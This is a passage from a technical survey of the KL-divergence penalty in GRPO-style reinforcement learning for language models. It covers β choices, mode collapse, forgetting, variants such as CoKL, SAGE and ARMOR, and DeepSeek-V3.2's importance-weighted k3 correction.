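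Real policies use the same weights for every problem, which gives a weak penalty more influence. The reward gradient varies from batch to batch, while the penalty consistently pushes the policy towards the reference model. Suppose a weight's reward gradients average zero and have a typical size of 1, and the penalty adds a steady 0.03. After 1,000 updates of fixed step size, the random part has moved the weight by about 32 units and the steady part by 30. The penalty can therefore erase behaviors that help only slightly, especially because k3 has a large gradient on tokens that have become very rare.

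It is also unclear whether groups with identical rewards contributed to Skywork's result. He and colleagues normally discard these groups because keeping them would increase the relative weight of the KL and entropy terms. But their formula for the ablation sums the penalty over all groups and divides by the number of tokens only in groups with mixed rewards. If the code followed the formula and a quarter of the tokens were in mixed groups, the penalty would have had up to four times its nominal weight. If the formula is wrong and the code discarded the identical-reward groups as usual, they cannot explain the plateau.

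### What the optimum allows

The exploration argument is that a policy kept near its reference model cannot learn solutions that the reference model rarely writes. The closed-form optimum is a good test of this because it separates what the objective allows from what training reaches. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, so the odds of a right answer are 1 to 99. The reverse-KL optimum multiplies these odds by e^(1/β). The table also gives the forward-KL optimum, which is more relevant to k3 in the loss.

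| β | Success rate, reverse KL | Success rate, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 70% |
| 0.04 | almost 100% | 96% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99.9% |

The penalty hardly limits accuracy at the values of β developers use, though at β = 1 it would keep the success rate on a hard problem low. Dymetman inverts the reverse-KL formula to find the β that gives a chosen success rate. A β of about 0.15 is small enough to raise the success rate from 1% to 90%.

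Dymetman also gives the smallest KL at which a policy can be right every time: −log of the initial success rate. For an initial rate of 1%, this is 4.6 for the whole response. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty is 0.0046, against a reward gain of 0.99. For a solution that the reference model writes once in a million attempts, the penalty would still be only 0.014.

This makes Skywork's KL curve harder to interpret. The distilled models write more than 10,000 tokens on average for an AIME problem, and a KL of 4.6 spread over 10,000 tokens is less than 0.0005 per token. A policy could in principle solve every such problem with a per-token KL that looks like zero on a graph. The evidence that the penalty hurts is therefore the accuracy curve. The harm must come from how training proceeds, since the optimal policy at β = 0.001 is nearly perfect.

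The penalty also cannot prevent the first discovery of a solution. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty has no gradient. Discovery then depends on whether the policy samples a correct answer. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, whatever β is. The penalty can only act later, by weakening what the policy has learned from a lucky success.

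### Why rare methods stay rare

The optimum has a more important limitation, which concerns the choice among right answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the relative probability of two responses under the optimal policy π* as

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

If both answers are right, the last term is zero, so β doesn't affect their relative probability. Suppose the 1% success rate is made up of a common method at 0.9% and a rare one at 0.1%. At a small β, the optimum gives them about 90% and 10%. The common method is still nine times as likely, and lowering β further would not change that ratio.

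The second method is only relatively rare, though. It has become a hundred times as likely as before, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 attempts has risen from 1.6% to 81%. A policy that reached this optimum would be much better than the reference model at finding both methods.

In actual training, the rare method can fare much worse, even without a penalty. In a simple model with one logit for each method and one for wrong answers, the average policy gradient raises each method's logit in proportion to how often the policy samples that method. The common method's logit therefore rises nine times as fast at first, which makes the method even more common. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the odds between the methods have grown from 9 to 1 to nearly 800 to 1, and the rare method's probability has risen only from 0.1% to 0.13%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation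 changes the speed of this process but not its average path.

The KL penalty opposes this drift. Once every answer in a group is right, the reward no longer distinguishes between the methods, and only the penalty pulls their odds back towards 9 to 1. The penalty's gradient on solved problems could therefore preserve variety among their solutions, and discarding those groups loses this benefit.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that a small penalty may be too weak for this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, with a reward of 1 for either "1" or "2". The optimal policy would have kept the base model's odds between the two answers. But across β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually "1", which the base model already preferred.

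He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a similar bias in a more realistic setting. They used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, with 32 attempts per theorem and β = 0.02. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest ones. The trained model proved more theorems than the original when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had several hundred.

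He, Fried and Welleck then raised β to 0.10. This helped stop the decline at large numbers of attempts, but did not substantially improve on the original model. The formula would suggest this result, since a stronger penalty protects the original odds without favouring rare proofs. To address this, they reduced the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter when it was among the more likely ones in its group. With two passes over each batch, the model trained this way solved 8,065 of 9,600 training theorems, against 7,860 with their original GRPO settings. The new reward does not account for the whole gain, because the improved version also used the higher β.

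### Whether β = 0 improves diversity

Removing the penalty does not make the policy favour rare answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that KL regularisation only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. If two outcomes are equally good but the policy samples one a tenth as often, that one gets ten times the reward each time it is sampled, so both are reinforced equally overall.

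Lowering β can also reduce variety when correct answers earn slightly different rewards. Suppose two correct methods are equally likely under the reference model, but one earns 0.01 less because of a length penalty. The optimal policy chooses the higher-reward method 1.3 times as often as the other at β = 0.04, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.001.

Limits on what a model can represent have a similar effect. In a toy experiment, Dymetman trained a policy to write three-token sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so it had no access to the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, three of the nine valid sequences, each repeating a single token, together had 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, one sequence had 97%. The policy could have stayed much closer to the original mixture of valid sequences only by producing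 valid sequences less often.

Direct tests on language models have given mixed results. They usually measure variety by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared GRPO runs with β = 0.001 and β = 0. Their pass@1 was similar, but the run with the penalty had a much lower pass@128, which supports removing the penalty. In the same paper, however, training without a penalty raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

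Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, found a small difference in the other direction. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged results over three sets of math problems. The last row shows their own method, described below.

| | Pass@1, % | Pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 25.8 | 70.1 |
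| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| GRPO with SAGE (branch version) | 28.4 | 72.9 |

The run without a penalty had the highest training reward of the three methods Lee and colleagues plotted, but it scored slightly lower than ordinary GRPO on both measures. They call this severe overfitting to the reward, which is too strong for gaps of 0.8 and 1.3 points. On one of the three sets, pass@1 for ordinary GRPO had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across five seeds. They trained only small adapters added to the model, which may have limited how far the policy could move even at β = 0.

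These results fit the view that setting β = 0 only removes a restraint. The policy may then learn a solution that the penalty would have weakened, or it may concentrate on a solution that was already likely. In the run at β = 0, it evidently concentrated enough for pass@256 to fall.

### Changing where the penalty pulls

Some researchers have kept the penalty but relaxed it where the policy most needs to change. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step. They pretrained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit numbers. Most errors came from a few "critical tokens", where the model treated a number as shorter than it was. The pretrained model was unusually uncertain at these tokens.

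The weighted penalty multiplies the ordinary KL penalty at each position by a measure of the reference model's certainty, raised to a power. The measure is 1 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token equal probability. With the ordinary penalty, the policy's probability of getting a critical token right often rose and then fell back to its starting level, much as Skywork's policy drifted back to its reference model. With the weighted penalty, that probability rose and stayed high, and accuracy was much better.

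This method needs adjusting for a larger vocabulary. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens in a vocabulary of 20, the measure is 0.77, and raising it to the tenth power cuts the penalty to 7% of full strength. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the same split gives 0.94, and the tenth power leaves 55% of the penalty. The method also depends on the reference model being uncertain where it is wrong, because a confident mistake would keep almost the full penalty.

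GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward so that all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. In each batch, they take the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model and give every other good answer a bonus of β times the gap in log-probability between the two. In the example with two methods, the rare one gets a bonus of β·log 9, which is 0.088 at β = 0.04 and just enough to cancel the ninefold difference at the optimum. In the task with "1" and "2", many runs then produced both numbers about equally often.

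The bonus is proportional to β, so this remedy disappears without the KL penalty. GRPO's usual normalisation would also inflate even a tiny bonus in a group where every answer is right, just as it inflates a KL penalty in the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues tested open-ended chat with an algorithm similar to RLOO, which does not have this problem.

SAGE changes the reference distribution by multiplying π_ref by a guide function q, which makes the optimum proportional to q·π_ref·exp(R/β). In the branch version, q rises above 1 wherever the policy's entropy exceeds a threshold, on the theory that lines of reasoning often diverge at such positions. Lee and colleagues searched correct answers to AIME problems for keywords that signal a proof by contradiction. Their frequency was 0.8% after ordinary GRPO and 3.3% with the branch version. This suggests that a rare method became more common, though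 keywords are a crude way to recognise it.

It is less clear how the branch version does this, because q has the same value for every token at a given position and so does not favour one continuation over another. If q enters GRPO's usual k3 loss, it multiplies the average pull towards the reference model at that position. SAGE would then strengthen the penalty where the policy is uncertain, while Vassoyan and colleagues weaken it where the reference model is uncertain. Both could help, since at an uncertain position the policy may need to keep several good options open or to unlearn a mistake, and entropy alone does not distinguish these cases.

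## Vision-language and continual training: cases where removal does harm

In the experiments so far, removing the KL penalty did the most damage when the samples came from older policies. Some researchers have reported other kinds of harm, mainly in vision-language models and in models trained on one task after another.

### A collapse that a tiny penalty prevented

In April 2025, a month after the DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers argued for dropping the KL penalty, *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported that training easily collapsed without it. The team trained Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how far apart two objects are. They built more than 100,000 questions from 3D scans and sampled 14 responses to each. Setting the penalty coefficient β to 0.0001 instead of 0 prevented the collapse.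 With that setting, the smaller model's score on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, rose from 23.3 to 35.4, and the larger model's from 32.2 to 40.7.

The evidence for the collapse is one graph of the format reward, which a response earns by putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags. The two models whose scores are given above were trained without a format reward, so the graph must come from another version of the training and can't show what would have happened to them at β = 0.

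It is surprising that such a small penalty made any difference. At β = 0.0001, the penalty matches an advantage of 1 only when a token is about 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model. The penalty may matter when the reward provides no gradient. If the policy loses the format so badly that all 14 responses receive zero reward, their advantages are also zero, and at β = 0 there is no gradient to restore the format. Any penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference model, which sometimes used the tags. Because Adam-type optimisers rescale small gradients, even a tiny pull could eventually produce steps of normal size.

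Liao and colleagues did not test this, and they suggest only that spatial questions may be unusual. A lower learning rate might also have worked. They used a rate of 10⁻⁵ for the smaller model, ten times the rate in Open-Reasoner-Zero, although they trained small adapters, which usually need higher rates.

### Better reasoning but worse general performance

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, found a trade-off instead of a collapse. Their method is called Asymmetric Policy Optimization (APO). They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 20,000 questions about images, many on mathematics and science, with eight responses per question. MathVista and MathVerse both test mathematics with images.

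| | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO with adaptive KL penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The run without a penalty learned faster and led for most of training, but its MathVista score eventually fell while that of the run with the ordinary penalty kept rising. It also did worse than that run on general image-understanding benchmarks. The paper shows this gap only in a graph and doesn't give β, so a smaller penalty might have protected general ability with less harm to reasoning.

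Hong, Guo and colleagues attribute the late drop in the MathVista score to forgetting. This is plausible, but the policy could also have overfitted to its 20,000 training questions.

Their adaptive penalty is weaker for correct responses to hard questions. If d is the share of wrong responses in a group, they multiply β for each correct response by

f(d) = 1 − exp(e·(d − 1))

where e is about 2.718. When four of eight responses are right, the correct ones keep 74% of the penalty. When only one is right, it keeps 29%. Wrong responses always keep the full penalty. The idea is that a rare success shows where the policy most needs to leave the reference model behind.

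Training for the final model combined this penalty with a method that discourages long wrong answers. The model's score rose from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU and from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar, both general benchmarks, so better reasoning did not require a loss of general ability.

### Forgetting one task while learning another

Continual training, in which a model learns several tasks in turn, makes forgetting easier to measure. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat, using a learned reward model to score the chat responses. The table gives average percent accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and the average chat reward. CoKL, in the last row, is their method.

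| | 0.6B, maths | 0.6B, chat | 1.7B, maths | 1.7B, chat | 4B, maths | 4B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No KL penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
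| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost almost all its accuracy in mathematics. Part of the drop may come from a change in how the model presents its answers, but this is still the clearest case of forgetting at β = 0.

It is much weaker evidence for GRPO's usual penalty. The team applied every KL penalty in the table to mathematics problems, drawn from 512 saved from the first stage, and none to the chat prompts. Raising β in GRPO would instead hold the chat responses near the reference model and protect mathematics only indirectly. Replaying old problems is closer to InstructGPT's remedy of mixing in pretraining data, which worked better than raising β.

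Reverse KL did worse than no penalty on the 4-billion-parameter model. The team tuned β only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, choosing 0.001 for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL, so the result may be due to poor tuning rather than a general weakness of reverse KL.

CoKL holds only the policy's correct behaviour near the reference model. An ordinary KL penalty resists changes in how often the policy is right, in its mixture of right answers, and in its mixture of wrong ones. The team wanted to preserve only the mixture of right answers, so they used

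KL(π_ref⁺‖π_θ⁺)

where the plus sign means that the distribution covers correct answers only, rescaled to sum to one. The gradient is

E[∇log π_θ(y)] over y from π_θ⁺ − E[∇log π_θ(y)] over y from π_ref⁺

Training therefore raises the probability of the reference model's correct answers and lowers that of the policy's current correct answers. If the two models' correct answers are distributed the same way, these effects cancel, however often the policy is right. In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem by a common method 0.9% of the time and by a rare one 0.1% of the time. A policy that uses them 90% and 10% of the time incurs no CoKL penalty, although it has moved very far from the reference model.

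The team proves that the best policy under this penalty always answers correctly, while the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty still gives some wrong answers. The difference is negligible at the small β values most developers use. The proof also assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, but they did not in the experiment.

CoKL preserved mathematics about as well as training on the reference model's correct answers (the row above it in the table), but it did better in chat, especially for the smallest model. Most of the mathematics preservation came from the stored correct answers. On a scale where 0 is the mathematics score without a penalty and 100 is the score before chat training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75 with CoKL and 4 when the term that uses those answers was removed.

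### When a fixed penalty blocks the next task

In *Reasoning Portability*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three image tasks in turn: answering questions from blind people, recognizing objects, and solving puzzles with abstract diagrams. At the start of each task, they reset the reference model to the current policy. Their baseline was GRPO with a fixed β of 0.15.

Their own method adjusts β for each question. The reference model reasons about the question and estimates the probability that its reasoning is correct. If this estimate is below 0.7, the method multiplies β by it, but never by less than 0.2. The penalty therefore stays at full strength where the reference model's reasoning seems correct and is weaker elsewhere.

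Adjusting the penalty instead of fixing it raised final average accuracy from 45.4% to 53.8% and reduced the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from 7.8 points to 4.8. However, two thirds of the gain in final accuracy came from the last task, diagram puzzles, where forgetting was impossible because no training followed. On those puzzles, the fixed-penalty run scored 36.0%, below the original model's 39.6%, while the adjusted-penalty run scored 52.5%. A β of 0.15 was apparently too strong for learning the new task.

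Hong, Liu and colleagues say that a weak or absent penalty can also stop learning, because the policy settles into a narrow set of responses and stops exploring. They report unstable training at a fixed β of 0.03, but give no scores for that run or for β = 0. Other parts of the algorithm may have mattered as much as the penalty. A version of DAPO with a KL penalty reached 55.9% without their method and 57.7% with it.

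### Rewards for confidence

The strongest reason for dropping the penalty was that a rule checks the answers. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied nearly the opposite case, in which a model is rewarded for its own confidence. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, using four measures of confidence as rewards and not testing during training whether the code worked. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose at first. The model then became more confident in both right and wrong answers, and accuracy stopped improving or fell.

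Their main runs had no KL penalty. The table compares them with runs at β = 0.005, using the final accuracy of each run.

| What the reward measures | Accuracy, β = 0 | Accuracy, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution over tokens | 9.3% | 13.0% |
| Low entropy over all possible tokens | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| Probability of the sampled tokens | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Gap between the two most likely tokens | 13.3% | 14.1% |

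The large difference in the first row is misleading because the run without a penalty was at step 200 and the run with one was only at step 80. Another run without a penalty, with 8 responses per problem instead of 16, scored 14.6% at step 80. Its responses were also about twice as long as those of the run with the penalty, so smaller groups seem to have slowed the collapse more than the penalty did.

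The penalty changed how some runs failed. With the last two rewards, the policies trained without it ended up with almost no randomness and wrote responses close to the 8,192-token limit. The policies trained with it kept more randomness, but their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens early in training to about 1,170.

The closed-form optimum suggests why such a small penalty has a limited effect. At β = 0.005, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a response by e^200. This is useful when the reward measures correctness, because the penalty barely limits accuracy. If the reward measures confidence instead, the best policy with the penalty is almost as overconfident as the best policy without it. A larger β might have prevented the overconfidence, but Jin and colleagues tried only one value above zero.

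### Sparse rewards and repeated updates

Training can also fail because the policy learns too much from a few samples. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.9, and each of several updates on the same batch pushes the policy towards that response. The collapses in the sparse-reward *Target Policy Optimization* experiments described earlier fit this pattern. But the KL penalty in those experiments measured distance from the policy that had generated the samples, so the results support limiting how far each round of updates moves the policy, not keeping it close to a reference model.

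In Jin and colleagues' experiments, repeated updates on the same samples strengthened the effect of the reward, whether good or bad. With rewards from real tests and no KL penalty, three passes over each batch raised final accuracy from 15.4% to 17.7%, although the researchers also changed a clipping setting for that run. With the reward for low entropy over all tokens, three passes lowered final accuracy from 13.9% to 8.3%.

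### When the penalty fails too

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence against treating a KL penalty as a reliable cure in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 37.1% after 140 steps, then fell while the training reward kept rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint with different penalties, using that checkpoint as the reference model.

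At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, it prevented the decline but also stopped further improvement. The results were similar with k2 and k3 in the loss. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to reverse KL, which penalises the policy only lightly for abandoning good responses. Consistent with this, they found that raising β reduced the reverse KL much faster than the forward KL. But k3 in the loss follows the forward-KL gradient at each token, so it should have preserved good responses better than k2 did. It didn't, perhaps because 16 updates per batch distorted its gradient, or because neither penalty can restore a line of reasoning that the policy no longer starts.

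Their remedy, ARMOR, supplies those lines of reasoning by adding a correct response from the reference model to each group, so the reward itself keeps reinforcing answers that the policy might otherwise lose. This requires about 25% more sampling.

ARMOR also replaces the usual ratio π_θ/π_old with

(α·π_θ + (1 − α)·π_ref) / (α·π_old + (1 − α)·π_ref)

where α is 0.9375 for this model. This loosens clipping for tokens that the reference model favours. Suppose such a token has a probability of 0.01 under the old policy and 0.5 under the reference model. If its advantage is positive, ordinary clipping at 1.28 stops rewarding it above 0.0128, while the new limit is 0.022. The policy can therefore relearn a good token faster.

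The added responses alone stabilised training, but accuracy peaked lower than with the full method. The new ratio alone raised the peak above 40%, but accuracy later fell. With both, accuracy reached 43.0% after 200 more steps. Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which probably inflates that figure. But accuracy also rose from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025 and from 38.3% to 42.5% on the science questions in GPQA.

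### What separates these cases from the successes

The abilities a model starts with affect how much it can lose when the KL penalty is removed. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO started from base models, whereas APO started from a model that could already follow instructions about images, and CoKL started from models that had just learned mathematics. But Skywork-OR1 started from models that could already reason well, and removing the penalty improved their mathematics scores.

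Skywork's comparison tested only mathematics, so it could not have detected harm to other abilities. Hong, Guo and colleagues would also have concluded that removing the ordinary penalty was an improvement if they had looked only at the MathVista and MathVerse scores in their table. They found the harm because they tested general ability and followed the scores over the whole run. Some of the disagreement about β = 0 may therefore come from differences in what researchers measured.

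The reliability of the reward is the best-supported condition, since Jin and colleagues tested it on the same model and training problems. Without a KL penalty, training stayed stable with rewards from tests but broke down with rewards for confidence. An imperfect reward does not always cause a collapse, since MT-R1-Zero improved with a learned reward and no KL penalty. Confidence is a particularly poor reward because the policy can raise it without improving its answers.

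Even with a reliable reward, performance can decline if the policy is trained on the same problems too often. At 512 problems per step, Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model reached its peak AIME 2024 score after about four passes through its training set. Qwen3-8B-Base peaked after about two. Open-Reasoner-Zero had more than seven times as many problems and updated the policy only once per batch. A larger or more varied training set may therefore protect against this decline better than a KL penalty, but none of these studies varied the size of the training set.

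## DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025: correcting the term and setting it by domain

Several of the runs that went wrong had updated the policy many times on the same batch, which is when GRPO's original penalty is least accurate. DeepSeek's researchers ran into this problem while scaling up reinforcement learning for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) to thousands of updates, with a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. They split each large batch into mini-batches and made several updates on it. They kept the KL term in the loss but changed its formula.

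### The fault and the correction

k3 estimates the reverse KL correctly only on samples from the current policy, but GRPO's loss averages it over samples from the old one.

In the two-token example, if the old policy again gave A a probability of 0.9 and the current policy gives it 0.95, k3 averages 0.82, while the true KL is 0.49.

The remedy is an importance weight, w = π_θ/π_old, which counts each sampled token in proportion to how often the current policy would produce it. For the choice at one position, given the text so far,

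KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = Σ π_θ·k3 = Σ π_old·w·k3 = E_old[w·k3]

where E_old is the average over the old policy's samples. The weight contains π_θ, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇(w·k3) = k3·∇w + w·∇k3

Since π_old is fixed, ∇w = w·∇log π_θ. The gradient of k3 is (1 − r)·∇log π_θ, as before. Adding the two terms gives

∇(w·k3) = w·(r − 1 − log r + 1 − r)·∇log π_θ = w·log(π_θ/π_ref)·∇log π_θ

The average of this expression over the old policy's samples is the gradient of the token-level reverse KL. The r terms cancel within each sample.

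On the first update of a batch, w equals 1, so multiplying by it doesn't change the value of the loss, but it does change the gradient because ∇w is not zero. At p = 0.9 in the example, k3 in the loss has a gradient of 0.400. Multiplying by w adds −0.202, which is the gradient of k3 in the reward, and the sum is the correct 0.198.

The correction therefore works only if the software differentiates through the weight. The table gives the average gradient for the off-policy case above, where the correct value is 0.14.

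| Estimate in the loss | No weight | Weight treated as a constant | Weight differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.14 |
| k2 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| k3 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

If the weight is treated as a constant, k3 again gives the forward-KL gradient, but k2 gives the correct gradient only in this case. Yao and colleagues note that without the weight, all three estimates have biased gradients on old samples, with k2 generally the least affected, which matches the first column. Shah and colleagues point out that a weighted k1 in the loss is also unbiased. However, its gradient has an extra w·∇log π_θ term on every sample, which averages to zero and only adds noise, so k3 is the better of the two.

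DeepSeek's researchers call the corrected gradient unbiased, which is true for the choice of each token but not for whole responses. The text before each token still comes from the old policy, and the KL term ignores how a token affects later ones. An exact correction for whole responses would need the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. Shah and colleagues warn that this ratio has high variance. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than it was under the old policy, the ratio is about 21,000.

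### The instability DeepSeek describes

*DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that the original k3 gives "disproportionately large, unbounded weights" to tokens that have become much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. According to the paper, the resulting noise builds up over many updates, degrades the samples and makes training unstable.

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.01. Then r is 50, and the coefficient of ∇log π_θ is 1 − 50 = −49. With the correction and w = 1, it is −3.9. If later updates on the same batch lower the token's probability to 0.001, the original coefficient becomes −499, while the corrected one shrinks to −0.6 because the current policy would now sample the token only a tenth as often.

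The effect of a weight of 50 depends on β. At DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, it adds only 0.05 to a multiplier that the reward typically sets at around 1, so one such token would hardly matter. At DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, it adds 2. Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs stayed stable with the uncorrected term, so it doesn't always fail.

The correction also makes the penalty much weaker where the policy has moved far from the reference model, because those large weights gave the original term its strong pull back towards behaviour the policy had nearly abandoned. In the two-token example at p = 0.99, the average pull towards the reference model falls from 0.49 to 0.045. If a developer applies the correction without changing β, any improvement could therefore come from the weaker penalty and not from the better gradient.

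### The earlier derivation by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues derived the same correction earlier in 2025, in their paper on KL penalties and old samples, which DeepSeek's researchers don't cite. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Zhang and colleagues present the weighted k3 as the fix for what they call a biased estimate of GRPO's intended objective.

Their framework, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), also explains what k3 measures. They show that its average is the unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence for quantities that need not sum to one:

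UKL(π_θ‖π_ref) = Σ π_θ·log(π_θ/π_ref) + Σ (π_ref − π_θ)

The second sum is zero for two complete next-token distributions, which leaves the ordinary reverse KL, but it can matter when some tokens are missing. DeepSeek's researchers recommend top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, and they apply the same cut to π_θ during training so that the sampling policy and π_θ choose from the same set. If the reference model has 95% of its probability on the remaining tokens and the software does not rescale it, k1 overstates the KL by 0.051 relative to a rescaled reference, and k3 by only 0.001. The corrected gradient is right in either case, because rescaling shifts every log-ratio by the same constant, which contributes nothing to the gradient on average.

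In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps on about 13,900 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem and β = 0.0001. The table shows final accuracy in percent with an 8,000-token context, averaged over 32 samples per question. The RPG rows show the versions that treat the whole coefficient of ∇log π_θ as a constant, which did best overall. AMC is another American mathematics competition.

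| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5 | 33.5 | 91.1 |
| DAPO | 54.4 | 44.7 | 93.8 |
| RPG, forward KL | 59.1 | 48.3 | 94.5 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 57.1 | 50.7 | 94.0 |

The reverse version's best checkpoint reached 52% on AIME 2025, above the 47% of the official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model.

These are good results, but they do not test the corrected GRPO term. The penalty in RPG measures distance from π_old, which Zhang and colleagues refresh periodically, so its purpose is closer to that of clipping than to that of a penalty for leaving a reference model. RPG also used DAPO's dynamic sampling, penalty for overlong responses and higher clipping limit, which probably explain much of its lead over GRPO. DAPO is the fairer comparison, and RPG beat it on AIME 2025 by six points, or about two of the 30 problems. But with a 4,000-token context, DAPO beat all four RPG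 versions on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, with 51.6% against 46.7% to 50.7%. The corrected term still needs to be tested with a pair of GRPO runs that differ only in the weight.

Their finding that β = 0.0001 beat 0.001 has a similar limit, because they ran that comparison with the forward KL from the old policy. It supports using a weak KL penalty on mathematics, but it is little evidence of how strongly to penalize a policy for diverging from a reference model.

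### A different strength for each domain

DeepSeek's researchers also report that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty. In some, such as mathematics, applying a fairly weak penalty "or even omitting it entirely" can improve performance. This finding is somewhat more credible because DeepSeek had just corrected the term and chose to keep it. It also agrees with the ablations for Skywork-OR1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero.

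The researchers could observe such differences because they trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on many kinds of task. They first trained separate specialist models in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. They used the specialists' outputs to train one model, then gave that model a single stage of GRPO that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. They scored the reasoning and agent tasks with rules. For general tasks, they used a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses against a rubric written for each prompt.

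The researchers name mathematics as a domain where a weaker penalty works better, but they name no domain that needs a stronger one. General tasks may have needed it, because a judge can be fooled in ways that an answer checker cannot. The researchers give no β for any domain, no ablation curves, and no comparison of the corrected and original terms. They also don't explain whether the penalty's strength varied only between the specialists, each of which had its own run, or also between prompts in the mixed stage. Variation between prompts would be harder to interpret, because all the prompts train the same weights. A penalty on chat prompts could also restrain the policy's mathematics, and unpenalised updates on mathematics could change how it chats.

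A β copied from DeepSeek-R1 would have a stronger effect here, because *DeepSeek-V3.2* computes the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. When the reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so omitting the division makes the same β weigh at least twice as much relative to the reward. Omitting it also removes the strongest objection to putting the penalty in the reward, but DeepSeek still kept the penalty in the loss.

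### Masking responses that the policy has moved away from

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a second safeguard that uses a KL divergence, this time measured from the old policy. For each response with a negative advantage, the training code averages log(π_old/π_θ) over the tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold δ, whose value the paper does not give, the code removes that response's reward term from the loss. The researchers reason that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while a bad response that it would no longer write can mislead it. They found that this masking stabilised some otherwise unstable runs.

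The mask can exclude a response whose tokens have each changed too little to be clipped. If every token in a bad response has become 5% less likely since the old policy wrote it, each token's ratio is 0.95, still above the usual lower clipping limit of 0.8, so ordinary GRPO would keep lowering their probabilities. The average log-ratio is 0.051, so a δ of 0.05 would mask the response.

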